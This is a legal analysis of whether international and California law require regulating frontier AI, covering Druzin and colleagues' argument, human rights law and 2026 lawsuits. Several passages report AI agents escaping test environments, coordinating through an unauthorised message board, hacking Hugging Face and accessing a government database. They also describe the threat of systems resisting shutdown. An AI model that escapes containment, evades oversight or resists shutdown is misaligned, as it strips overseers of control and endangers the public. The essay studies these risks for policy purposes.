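Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They do not rely on any AI treaty. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many experts think AI could cause human extinction, and nobody can show that the chance is zero.
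2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so a state cannot cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off action against such a threat.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives. This includes threats that come from private companies, have no human author or cross a border.
4. States must therefore regulate AI now.

### How likely extinction has to be

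Druzin and colleagues warn that people might lose control of a system more intelligent than they are, partly because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. They also warn that designers might specify the goal badly, so that the system pursues something nobody wanted. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, but they accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists.

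Evidence that developers can lose control of their systems has since become more concrete. In September 2026 a UN scientific panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Governments can no longer call loss of control purely theoretical, although these incidents do not show that AI could kill everyone.

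A chance above zero cannot be enough to create a legal duty. Nobody could prove that the Large Hadron Collider posed zero risk, but Germany's constitutional court still required its opponents to explain coherently how the harm would occur. Druzin and colleagues also cite a better standard from the law of the sea, which requires a state to act on "plausible indications of potential risks". The expert warnings and the 2026 incidents probably meet that standard for loss of control. The same evidence is weaker for extinction, so the argument would be easier to defend if it also covered catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone.

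### Whether the precautionary principle is binding law

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under this version, governments should not put off cost-effective protection against environmental damage merely because the science is unsettled. The declaration is not a treaty, but treaties on climate change, fishing, toxic chemicals and genetically modified organisms contain similar language.

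International judges have been slower to say that the principle binds states that have not accepted it in a treaty.

| Year | Who ruled | Position on the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Outside environmental law, it "still awaits authoritative formulation". |
| 2006 | A WTO panel | No international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. |
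| 2011 | The seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal | There is a trend towards making it customary law. |
| 2024 | The full law of the sea tribunal | States must apply it when controlling marine pollution from greenhouse gases. |
| 2025 | The World Court | It helps to define due diligence. The judges did not declare it a separate rule of custom. |

Druzin and colleagues cite the first four rulings, including the two that count against them, and conclude that support for the principle is relatively strong. Scholars are also divided over whether it plays a role outside environmental law. Philippe Sands and Jacqueline Peel think it does, while Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that its reach was limited to the environment. Druzin and colleagues reply that governments created environmental law largely to protect human life and health, and have since applied precaution to food, medicines and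 chemicals.

That is a good reason to extend the principle to AI, but it does not prove that the principle already binds states in that field. Druzin and colleagues mention the United States and the European Union as examples but do not make the worldwide comparison of legal systems that the International Law Commission's test requires. They could instead rely on principles formed within the international system, but lawyers dispute that category. Judges have hesitated over precaution in general for more than 25 years, so they are unlikely to accept it for the first time in a case about AI.

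### What precaution would demand

Even if the principle is binding, it might not require a state to do anything. The Australian scholar James Crawford described a weak reading, under which uncertainty justifies regulation. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a Brazilian judge at the World Court, thought the principle could also oblige a state to act.

For the stronger reading, Druzin and colleagues rely partly on the seabed chamber's 2011 opinion on states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. The chamber said that a sponsoring state fails in its duty of due diligence if it disregards plausible signs of danger. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), about a gold mine that used cyanide. The European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess the mine's risks properly and inform the public.

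Both authorities are stronger than the claim that precaution is a general principle, because in each, precaution helped define a duty that already bound the state. The World Court used precaution the same way in its climate opinion. Druzin and colleagues could therefore drop the disputed claim and still argue that due diligence and the right to life require precaution.

Their most demanding suggestion is to reverse the burden of proof. Normally the person who objects to an activity must show that it is dangerous. Under a reversed burden, developers could not put an AI product on the market until they had shown it was safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical because the developer holds most of the information, but concede that it lacks sufficient international support. The World Court declined to reverse the burden in the *Pulp Mills* case. Druzin and colleagues also write that developers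 should "fully understand" the threat before release. That standard would rule out nearly every frontier model, because no developer fully understands how its models work.

The weak reading still helps a government that wants to regulate. If another country challenged the government's AI restrictions as a trade barrier, the government could cite a 2001 WTO ruling on asbestos. That ruling allows a state protecting health to rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources.

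### The replies on cost and uncertainty

The legal scholar John McGinnis thinks there is "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the danger is speculative, and that regulators will know more if they wait. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of a technology policy institute in Washington, warn that precaution would slow innovation and economic growth.

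Druzin and colleagues respond to the objection about uncertainty by arguing that proof may come too late, because people who lose control of a superior intelligence might never regain it. They compare AI with climate change in 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN said of conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." McGinnis's advice to wait makes sense only if a clear warning comes while governments still have time to act on it.

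They distinguish a cost-effective measure from one that passes a cost-benefit test. The Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, which means achieving the chosen level of safety as cheaply as possible. A government does not first have to show that safety is worth more than the lost benefits. They also point out that Cass Sunstein, the American scholar whose criticism of precaution McGinnis relies on, makes an exception for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Sunstein calls this exception the Anti-Catastrophe Principle and favours a large margin of safety against such catastrophes.

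This answers the objection that regulators must do a full cost-benefit calculation before they act, but gives them little help in choosing a measure. Sunstein was also proposing a policy, not describing a legal duty. Druzin and colleagues are right that no aim could justify developing AI if the result were extinction, but a regulator has to compare measures that each lower an unknown risk by an unknown amount. A measure that delays a medical discovery may also lead to deaths, and UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to protect the right to life.

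### The right to life

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the regional human rights treaties protect the right to life, and Druzin and colleagues argue that this right also binds states outside those treaties through customary international law. The right forbids arbitrary killing and also obliges states to protect people from others, a duty lawyers call a positive obligation.

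The positive obligation can apply even when the danger does not come from a person. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for failing to protect residents of a mountain town from mudslides. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, lists disease, traffic accidents and environmental damage among the threats that states must address. The obligation could therefore cover an AI system that no one controls, which the rules on complicity do not cover.

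Courts disagree about how foreseeable the threat must be. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), after a teacher shot a pupil and the pupil's father, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person. In 1997 it rejected a complaint from residents near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger. The risk of an AI disaster at some uncertain date would probably fail both tests.

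The Human Rights Committee uses a wider test. In its General Comment No. 36, published in 2019, it wrote that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. It endorsed a precautionary approach, though only for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. General comments are influential but do not bind states.

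Druzin and colleagues rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the committee considered sea level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. But the Torres Strait Islanders who brought the case won only on other rights. Their right-to-life claim failed because the committee thought Australia still had time to protect them. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI. A claimant would then need evidence that the danger is close or that protection has to begin long before it arrives.

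The European Court's cases on dangerous industries are more helpful to the argument. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby homes, killing 39 people. An expert report had warned of such an explosion two years earlier. The court held that states must regulate dangerous activities in advance, even if no particular person is under threat. However, engineers understand how rubbish produces methane, and the court ruled after people had died. Applying the principle to frontier AI would extend it to a harm that has not occurred and a mechanism that experts dispute.

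### Across borders

A model developed in California can harm people anywhere, but human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction. In 2017, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights interpreted that term broadly, saying that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if activities on its territory cause it. In General Comment No. 36, the Human Rights Committee applied a similar rule to companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on lives abroad.

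The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in April 2024. Six young people from Portugal had sued Portugal and 32 other countries over climate change, and the court refused to hold the other 32 answerable to people in Portugal merely because their emissions had effects there. The United States likewise maintains that the covenant protects only people who are on its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues are too confident when they state that the broader rule "clearly" covers AI.

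This problem is much smaller when the risk is extinction, because people in the developer's own country are threatened too. A resident of Britain could complain that the British government was failing to protect her from a British developer, without having to show that the government's duty to protect extended abroad. The duty of prevention also avoids the problem, since states owe that duty to one another.

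### What "regulate" would require

Druzin and colleagues take the content of the duty from the European Court's cases on dangerous activities and disasters. Under those cases, a state must keep assessing the risk and pass rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision. The rules must require the people in charge to take practical steps to protect the public. Druzin and colleagues do not propose particular rules for frontier AI, but the duty could mean a licence to deploy a model, security requirements for its files and inspections of the developer.

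A state must also investigate deaths and punish those at fault. Druzin and colleagues think that developers who go ahead with a system knowing they cannot predict what it will do should bear more responsibility. Legislators could write that into a criminal statute, but the international law on complicity does not currently provide for it.

Governments choose their own methods, so a court could more easily condemn a complete lack of rules than weak ones. The EU could point to its AI Act, which requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems. Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly address extinction, but the EU's 2025 code of practice for the most capable models covers loss of control. California's governor vetoed a frontier AI safety bill in 2024, then signed a milder one in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It would be difficult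 to show that such measures fall below an international minimum, because nobody has defined one.

### A duty on the government, not on the developer

If the argument succeeds, the duty falls on the state where the developer is based. Druzin and colleagues accept that human rights law does not require private companies to take precautions against extinction. They think this is out of step with the power of large technology companies and that the law may change. For now, a company could release a dangerous model without breaking international human rights law, even if its government broke that law by allowing the release.

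The developer would be affected only when its government passed a law or refused a licence. Druzin and colleagues see an advantage in human rights law because courts and committees already exist to hear complaints, whereas someone relying on precaution alone might find no tribunal with jurisdiction.

That advantage is smallest where most frontier developers are based. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 but declared its main provisions not self-executing, so American courts will not enforce them. It has not let the Human Rights Committee hear individual complaints. People can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, but the United States does not treat the commission's recommendations as binding. China has signed the covenant without ratifying it.

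Britain is a more promising target, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints against the British government. But an individual would struggle to show that AI threatens her more than anyone else, and the court created its more generous standing rule for associations specifically for climate change.

### The Council of Europe's convention

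Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI in general, through the Council of Europe. The Council has 46 member states, is separate from the European Union, and also created the European Convention on Human Rights. The United States, Canada, Japan and other non-member countries joined the negotiations.

The AI treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature on 5 September 2024 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must provide for transparency, oversight and accountability for harm. Each party must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or ban, but need not impose one.

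The convention would not add much to the argument from the right to life. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the convention is not intended to create new human rights obligations, and a government may be able to comply by keeping its existing laws.

For companies, the convention gives each government a choice. It can apply the convention's principles to private developers or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks they create. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records how three parties or signatories have chosen:

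- Norway will apply the convention's principles to private companies.
- The EU will do so through its AI Act, for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures.

The convention also excludes national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still comply with international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the security exemption as a blanket one and notes that it applies regardless of what type of organisation does the work, so it can cover a private developer. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had asked for a narrower exemption, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. The assembly also urged members to apply the convention fully to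 private companies.

The remaining exclusion covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The text does not settle whether this exclusion applies when a developer keeps its strongest model inside the company and staff use it to write software. The developer could argue that it has not made the model available, and a government could answer that the staff are already using it.

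The convention is not yet in force. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect only after a further three months. In late October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification. The EU had ratified on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Because of the waiting period, the convention cannot take effect before February 2027. The American signature alone does not oblige the United States to carry it out.

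### An agency, a moratorium and an emergency plan

Other international lawyers have focused on the institutions that new rules would need. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, imagines an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The atomic agency helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they accept checks that they are not making weapons. Chesterman's agency would coordinate the enforcement of "red lines" against weaponised or uncontainable AI, though governments would still do most of the enforcing. Industry would develop standards for ordinary risks. He thinks voluntary restraint would fail because AI research is too competitive and dispersed for scientists to police it themselves.

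A treaty might also halt the most dangerous development, for example by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce asks how such a treaty would be enforced against private companies. Inspectors under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties deal mainly with governments, so he suggests learning from the International Criminal Court, which applies international rules directly to individuals.

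Pearce would borrow the court's principle of complementarity, under which it acts only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to do so. He would also borrow its detailed rules on how states must cooperate, because a company might keep its staff, data centres and headquarters in different countries. He worries that a company could develop a forbidden system where the rules are lax and profit from it elsewhere.

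Pearce concedes that the court tries only individuals, that the crimes it tries are far graver than exceeding a computing limit, and that governments are unlikely to give an international criminal court power over AI. The court has no police force, so it relies on states to make arrests, and the United States and China are not members. His point about cooperation is probably the most useful, because a moratorium treaty could include duties to cooperate without creating a court.

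Jon Truby, a legal scholar in Singapore, wants a UN-backed plan for what to do if prevention fails, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. The plan would set out warning signs, triggers for declaring a crisis and measures for shutting systems down. A single authorised channel would handle containment and any communication with the AI, so that governments and companies did not undermine each other's efforts.

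Truby bases the plan on due diligence, the prevention of cross-border harm and the protection of life, so his legal argument resembles that of Druzin and colleagues. Governments might accept an emergency plan more readily than a licensing system because it need not delay any company's product. But to carry out the plan, a developer's home government would need legal power to order a shutdown, which it would have to create before the emergency.

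### Asking the World Court

No state or UN body appears to have formally proposed asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI. The request for an opinion on climate change offers a model. The students behind it persuaded their own governments before seeking support outside the Pacific (Northeastern University School of Law, *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026).

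In the General Assembly's 2026 debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States would probably oppose a request to the World Court, but it could not veto one in the General Assembly.

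The judges' answer would depend heavily on how the request was worded. If the Assembly asked whether deploying frontier AI is lawful, they would probably find no specific ban, as the court did with nuclear weapons in 1996. But if it asked what states must do about AI risks that cross borders, they could apply the duty of prevention without deciding how likely extinction is.

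## Lawsuits against frontier AI developers in 2026, and how a treaty claim would fare

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit organisations asked a California state court to stop five companies from developing more capable AI models. Four days later, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, also in state court. Both suits followed incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control and broke into other organisations' computers. Both rely on state law, which binds companies without a treaty. Nobody has yet brought a case about frontier AI before the International Court of Justice.

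### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

In *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, four organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

The California nonprofits want an injunction that would bar each defendant from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day of filing, even for internal use, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The injunction would also bar defendants from letting AI systems autonomously carry out or direct research into more capable systems. The companies could keep selling their existing models.

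Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- using AI systems to improve AI systems recursively
- developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
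- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That wording closely follows the definition of a nuisance in California's civil code.

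Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction". It also quotes a document that Anthropic filed before selling its shares to the public, in which the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry can underwrite.

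Judges can normally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, so the defendants will find it hard to argue that the danger is imaginary. But Amodei's figure is a personal estimate about AI in general and does not show how likely Anthropic's next model is to hurt anyone.

The terms of the freeze would also cause problems. A judge would need a way to decide whether a new model is "more capable" than an existing one when it might be better at biology and worse at programming. The order would hold each defendant at its own capability level and bind no other developer, so one outside the case could overtake all five.

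Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of 13 November, the day after the filing, no defendant had answered in court and no judge had ruled.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta makes a narrower claim, about how OpenAI tests its models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment they could escape, and missed or ignored warning signs for weeks. Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had assured the public that it monitored such tests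 closely.

Bonta relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on section 3494 of the civil code, which lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance. He wants civil penalties, an injunction and an order to remove the nuisance (abatement). In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's office argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

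OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). He said that OpenAI takes the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards. This reply may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors. It could also hurt OpenAI, because a company that knew of a common problem can hardly claim that the resulting incidents were unforeseeable.

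Bonta's case is easier to prove than the nonprofits' because he can compare OpenAI's public assurances with its records and does not have to persuade a judge that AI might destroy humanity. An order about testing would still matter for the most dangerous models, since a company tests a model before anyone outside can use it.

### Suits by other states, and one against slowing down

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) says the suit accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. In September, the state sought a court order that would let OpenAI build new models only under independent supervision. Claims Journal reported that the motion was still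 pending in mid-November. Although no court had ordered a pause, OpenAI said after Florida filed the motion that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. The eight states also want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Judges could rule differently on that request, and OpenAI would then have to obey the strictest order that applied to it.

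AI users in Florida and California have also accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking antitrust law by publicly agreeing to slow down, or "pace the frontier", as Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reported. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* also covered the case. Companies that slowed down because a court ordered it would have a good defence, since obeying an injunction is not an agreement with competitors.

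### Why the plaintiffs chose state law

The Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco* had already closed the Alien Tort Statute to nearly all plaintiffs when these groups sued. The Unfair Competition Law has several features that international law lacks.

California's unfair competition law covers a very wide range of conduct. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* against a group of jewellers quotes the law's definition of unfair competition: "any unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice". A claimant needs to show only one of the three, which Californian lawyers call prongs.

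Under the "unlawful" prong, a business that breaks almost any other law, state or federal, also commits unfair competition. In 2023 San Diego used the prong against shops that kept selling flavoured tobacco after the city and the state had banned it. The underlying law need not give private people a right to sue. California's Supreme Court decided in 1998 that a private company could sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children, although the ban was a criminal statute that only prosecutors could enforce. In 2013 the same court let a bank's customers base a claim on a federal law after Congress had repealed their right to sue under it.

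The "unfair" prong can cover a practice that no other statute forbids. California's appeal courts disagree about how to apply it in consumer suits. Some weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness. Others require the claimant to show that the practice offends a public policy found in a particular constitutional provision, statute or regulation.

Nonprofits can also sue more easily in California than in federal court. Voters narrowed the state's law in 2004, so a private claimant must now have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation meets this test if it diverts staff time or money to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it isn't simply spending them on the lawsuit. The plaintiffs in the AI case say they had to divert resources from other planned work. A year after the California ruling, the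 US Supreme Court took the opposite approach for federal courts, holding that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing".

Finally, judges can act before a practice begins. In a case against the carmaker Hyundai, the California Attorney General cited provisions allowing an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. Private claimants cannot win damages under this law, only injunctions and the return of money or property they have lost. An injunction suits a claimant who wants to stop a release. Public prosecutors can also collect penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation.

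### Whether a treaty can come in through the "unlawful" prong

Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) accuses the companies of building systems that proliferate biological weapons. A treaty forbids states to develop such weapons, and section 175 of the federal criminal code implements it. A Californian claimant could therefore try to base a claim on a violation of section 175, and so enforce a treaty rule that private people otherwise cannot.

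Borrowing section 175 gives the claimant a right to sue, but the claimant would still have to prove everything the section requires, including that the developer knowingly helped someone obtain a weapon. A release to the general public would probably not meet that test.

A claimant could instead rely on the treaty itself, but a judge would probably refuse to apply it if it is not self-executing. A self-executing treaty would help the claimant only if it governed companies' conduct, and the main candidates are addressed to states.

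The treaty might help a claimant more under the "unfair" prong. Where the court looks for an established public policy, a claimant could argue that section 175 expresses Congress's policy that nobody should help to spread biological weapons. A release that made such weapons much easier to build might offend that policy even if the developer broke no criminal law. The developer would answer that Congress chose to punish only people who help knowingly, and that a judge should not use the "unfair" prong to punish anyone else. That objection is serious, but this argument is still the most promising way to use a treaty in these cases.

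Borrowing a federal statute may also help a developer move a state case to federal court. Defendants can sometimes do this, as Exxon Mobil, which is not a Californian company, did when environmental groups accused it of creating a public nuisance with single-use plastics. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let some of the groups' claims proceed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California, so they generally couldn't remove a case from that state's courts merely because the two sides come from different states. They would need a federal question, which a claim built on section 175 may supply.

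### Proof, politics and federal law

The nonprofits have much better evidence than the collider's opponents had in *Sancho*, because some of the harm they fear has already happened on a small scale. They would still struggle to win a freeze on all progress, because a judge who accepted every allegation about escaped agents could instead order the companies to test in secure conditions, monitor the tests and report failures. To justify a freeze, the nonprofits would have to prove that no narrower order would protect the public.

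American courts are also divided over whether a manufacturer can create a public nuisance by selling a lawful product. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it poisoned children, but said that making and selling the paint would not have been enough. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against an opioid manufacturer because it thought public nuisance law did not apply to disputes over products. Bonta can avoid much of this difficulty because OpenAI's own agents did the damage. A claimant who fears that criminals will misuse a model has to rely on the lead paint decision, but the danger in that case did not depend on what buyers intended.

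The companies will also argue that elected officials should make this decision. California judges can decline to hear an unfair competition claim if it would draw them into complex economic policy that legislators or regulators are better placed to settle. A freeze on an industry's most valuable products is close to a textbook example of such a claim. The companies can add that California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to publish their safety plans but doesn't stop them from building models.

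That second point is weaker than it looks, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that although the Unfair Competition Law does not apply to conduct the legislature has actually permitted, the legislature does not permit conduct merely by failing to ban it. Requiring a developer to publish its safety plans does not permit the developer to do everything in them.

Federal preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, could end these cases. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Barmann noted that a comprehensive AI bill backed by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress when California sued. If Congress passes a bill that displaces state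 law on frontier models, the outcome of these cases will largely depend on whether it spares general laws such as the Unfair Competition Law.

Even without a new statute, the companies could argue that a state court's freeze would interfere with foreign policy. In 2003 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it conflicted with the President's approach to negotiating with European governments. The White House has said it wants American developers to stay ahead of China. It also has its own safety accord, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026. EconoTimes points out that the accord calls for outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timetable or penalty. A voluntary accord seems a weak basis for overriding a state's power to protect its residents from dangerous business practices. A total freeze would be more vulnerable to the foreign-policy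 argument than an order about testing.

### Protesters who plead necessity

Members of the protest group Stop AI tried to raise the danger of AI in a criminal court. They had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and planned to argue necessity as a defence. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked onto a theatre stage to serve Altman with a subpoena to testify at their trial.

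California recognises a necessity defence. A defendant must show that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger and did not help to cause the emergency. She must also have reasonably believed that the act was necessary.

In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled out the necessity defense in federal cases of indirect civil disobedience, where people break a law they do not object to in order to change a policy elsewhere. Stop AI's members could argue that the ruling does not cover them, because blocking a developer's door obstructs the dangerous work itself. But a blockade delays a company by a few hours, and they would have to convince a jury that the delay prevented some harm. It would be even harder to show that they had no legal alternative, because a prosecutor could cite every suit like the nonprofits' as something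 they could have done instead.

### One dangerous model in five courts

Suppose a developer in California plans to release a new model in six weeks. In the developer's own tests, novices using the model completed far more of the steps towards a biological weapon than novices with only the internet. An employee leaks the results. The developer says its filters will block dangerous requests, and nobody knows of a specific person planning an attack.

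| Court | Rule | Whom it binds | Who may sue | What the claimant must prove | Remedy | Likeliest point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal court | Biological Weapons Convention, through section 175 | People and companies | The US government | The developer knowingly helps someone obtain a weapon | Injunction | Knowledge |
| California court | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Companies | The attorney general, or a nonprofit that has lost money or property | The release is unlawful, unfair or an unreasonable danger to the public | Injunction | Likelihood of harm |
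| Dutch civil court | Duty of care, interpreted with human rights | Companies | A qualifying foundation or association | A careful developer would not release the model as planned | Order backed by penalty payments | Enforcement in California |
| European Court of Human Rights | Right to life | The home state, if it is a member | A victim, or possibly an association | The state failed to regulate a serious danger it knew about | Finding of a violation, and compensation | Access to the court |
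| World Court | Duty of prevention | The home state | Another state | The state did not use due diligence against significant cross-border harm | Order to the state | Jurisdiction |

### The federal court

A private claimant would have almost nothing to rely on. The convention gives individuals no right to sue, and only the government can seek an injunction under section 175. A claimant could still bring state-law claims such as negligence, which federal courts can hear when the two sides come from different states, but would also need standing. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that people who feared government surveillance lacked standing because future harm must be "certainly impending" and theirs depended on guesses about what others would decide. The harm in a claim against an AI developer would similarly depend on what an unidentified criminal might do.

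The government would have standing but would lack the evidence it needs. The leaked tests do not prove that the developer knows of an organisation waiting to use the model for a weapon, or that it has deliberately avoided finding out about one. The government's case would be much stronger if investigators found that a terrorist group had asked for access and the developer planned to grant it.

### The California court

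This is probably the claimant's best chance, particularly if the attorney general brings the case. The leaked tests concern one model and one danger, so the judge would not have to form a view about the future of AI. The claimant could also ask for a modest order that bars release only until independent experts have tried to get past the filters and reported to the court.

With six weeks left, the outcome would depend on whether the court granted a temporary order. A California judge weighs the claimant's chance of winning at trial and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other. If a public authority shows that it will probably win under a statute that provides for injunctions, California judges also presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Federal judges apply a stricter test, which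 requires irreparable harm to be likely.

How the developer plans to release the model would matter a great deal. If it sells access through its own servers, it can monitor users, improve the filters and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A judge might reasonably consider those safeguards enough. If it publishes the model's files, users can remove the filters, and nobody can recall the copies. The developer might then argue that publishing the files is speech, which American judges very rarely forbid in advance, but courts have not settled whether a model's files count as speech.

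The claim would most likely fail at showing that the model's abilities would lead to harm. The developer's experts would say that a novice who knows the steps still needs materials, equipment and practice, and that other models already give similar help. To answer the first point, the claimant would want laboratory results as well as scores on written questions. The claimant could answer the second only if the tests compared the new model with its competitors. A judge who still thought an attack unlikely could grant a short delay because of how severe the attack would be, but probably not a permanent ban.

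### The Dutch civil court

A Dutch judge would start from the ordinary law on dangerous situations. In 1965 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a drinks delivery man left a cellar hatch open in an Amsterdam café and a customer fell in. It told judges to consider how likely people are to be careless, how likely an accident then is, how serious the injuries could be, and how much trouble a precaution would have been. For the AI model, the possible injuries are enormous, and delaying deployment for testing would be comparatively little trouble.

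The claimant could cite treaties in support of the claim, using the right to life and the ban on biological weapons to show how seriously states take this danger. The judge could use both in deciding what a careful developer owes to others. The problem that defeated the percentage order against Shell would be smaller here, because the judge would have to decide only whether to allow one release, rather than choose a figure. The claimant would still need better evidence that the harm is probable than the Peruvian farmer had against RWE.

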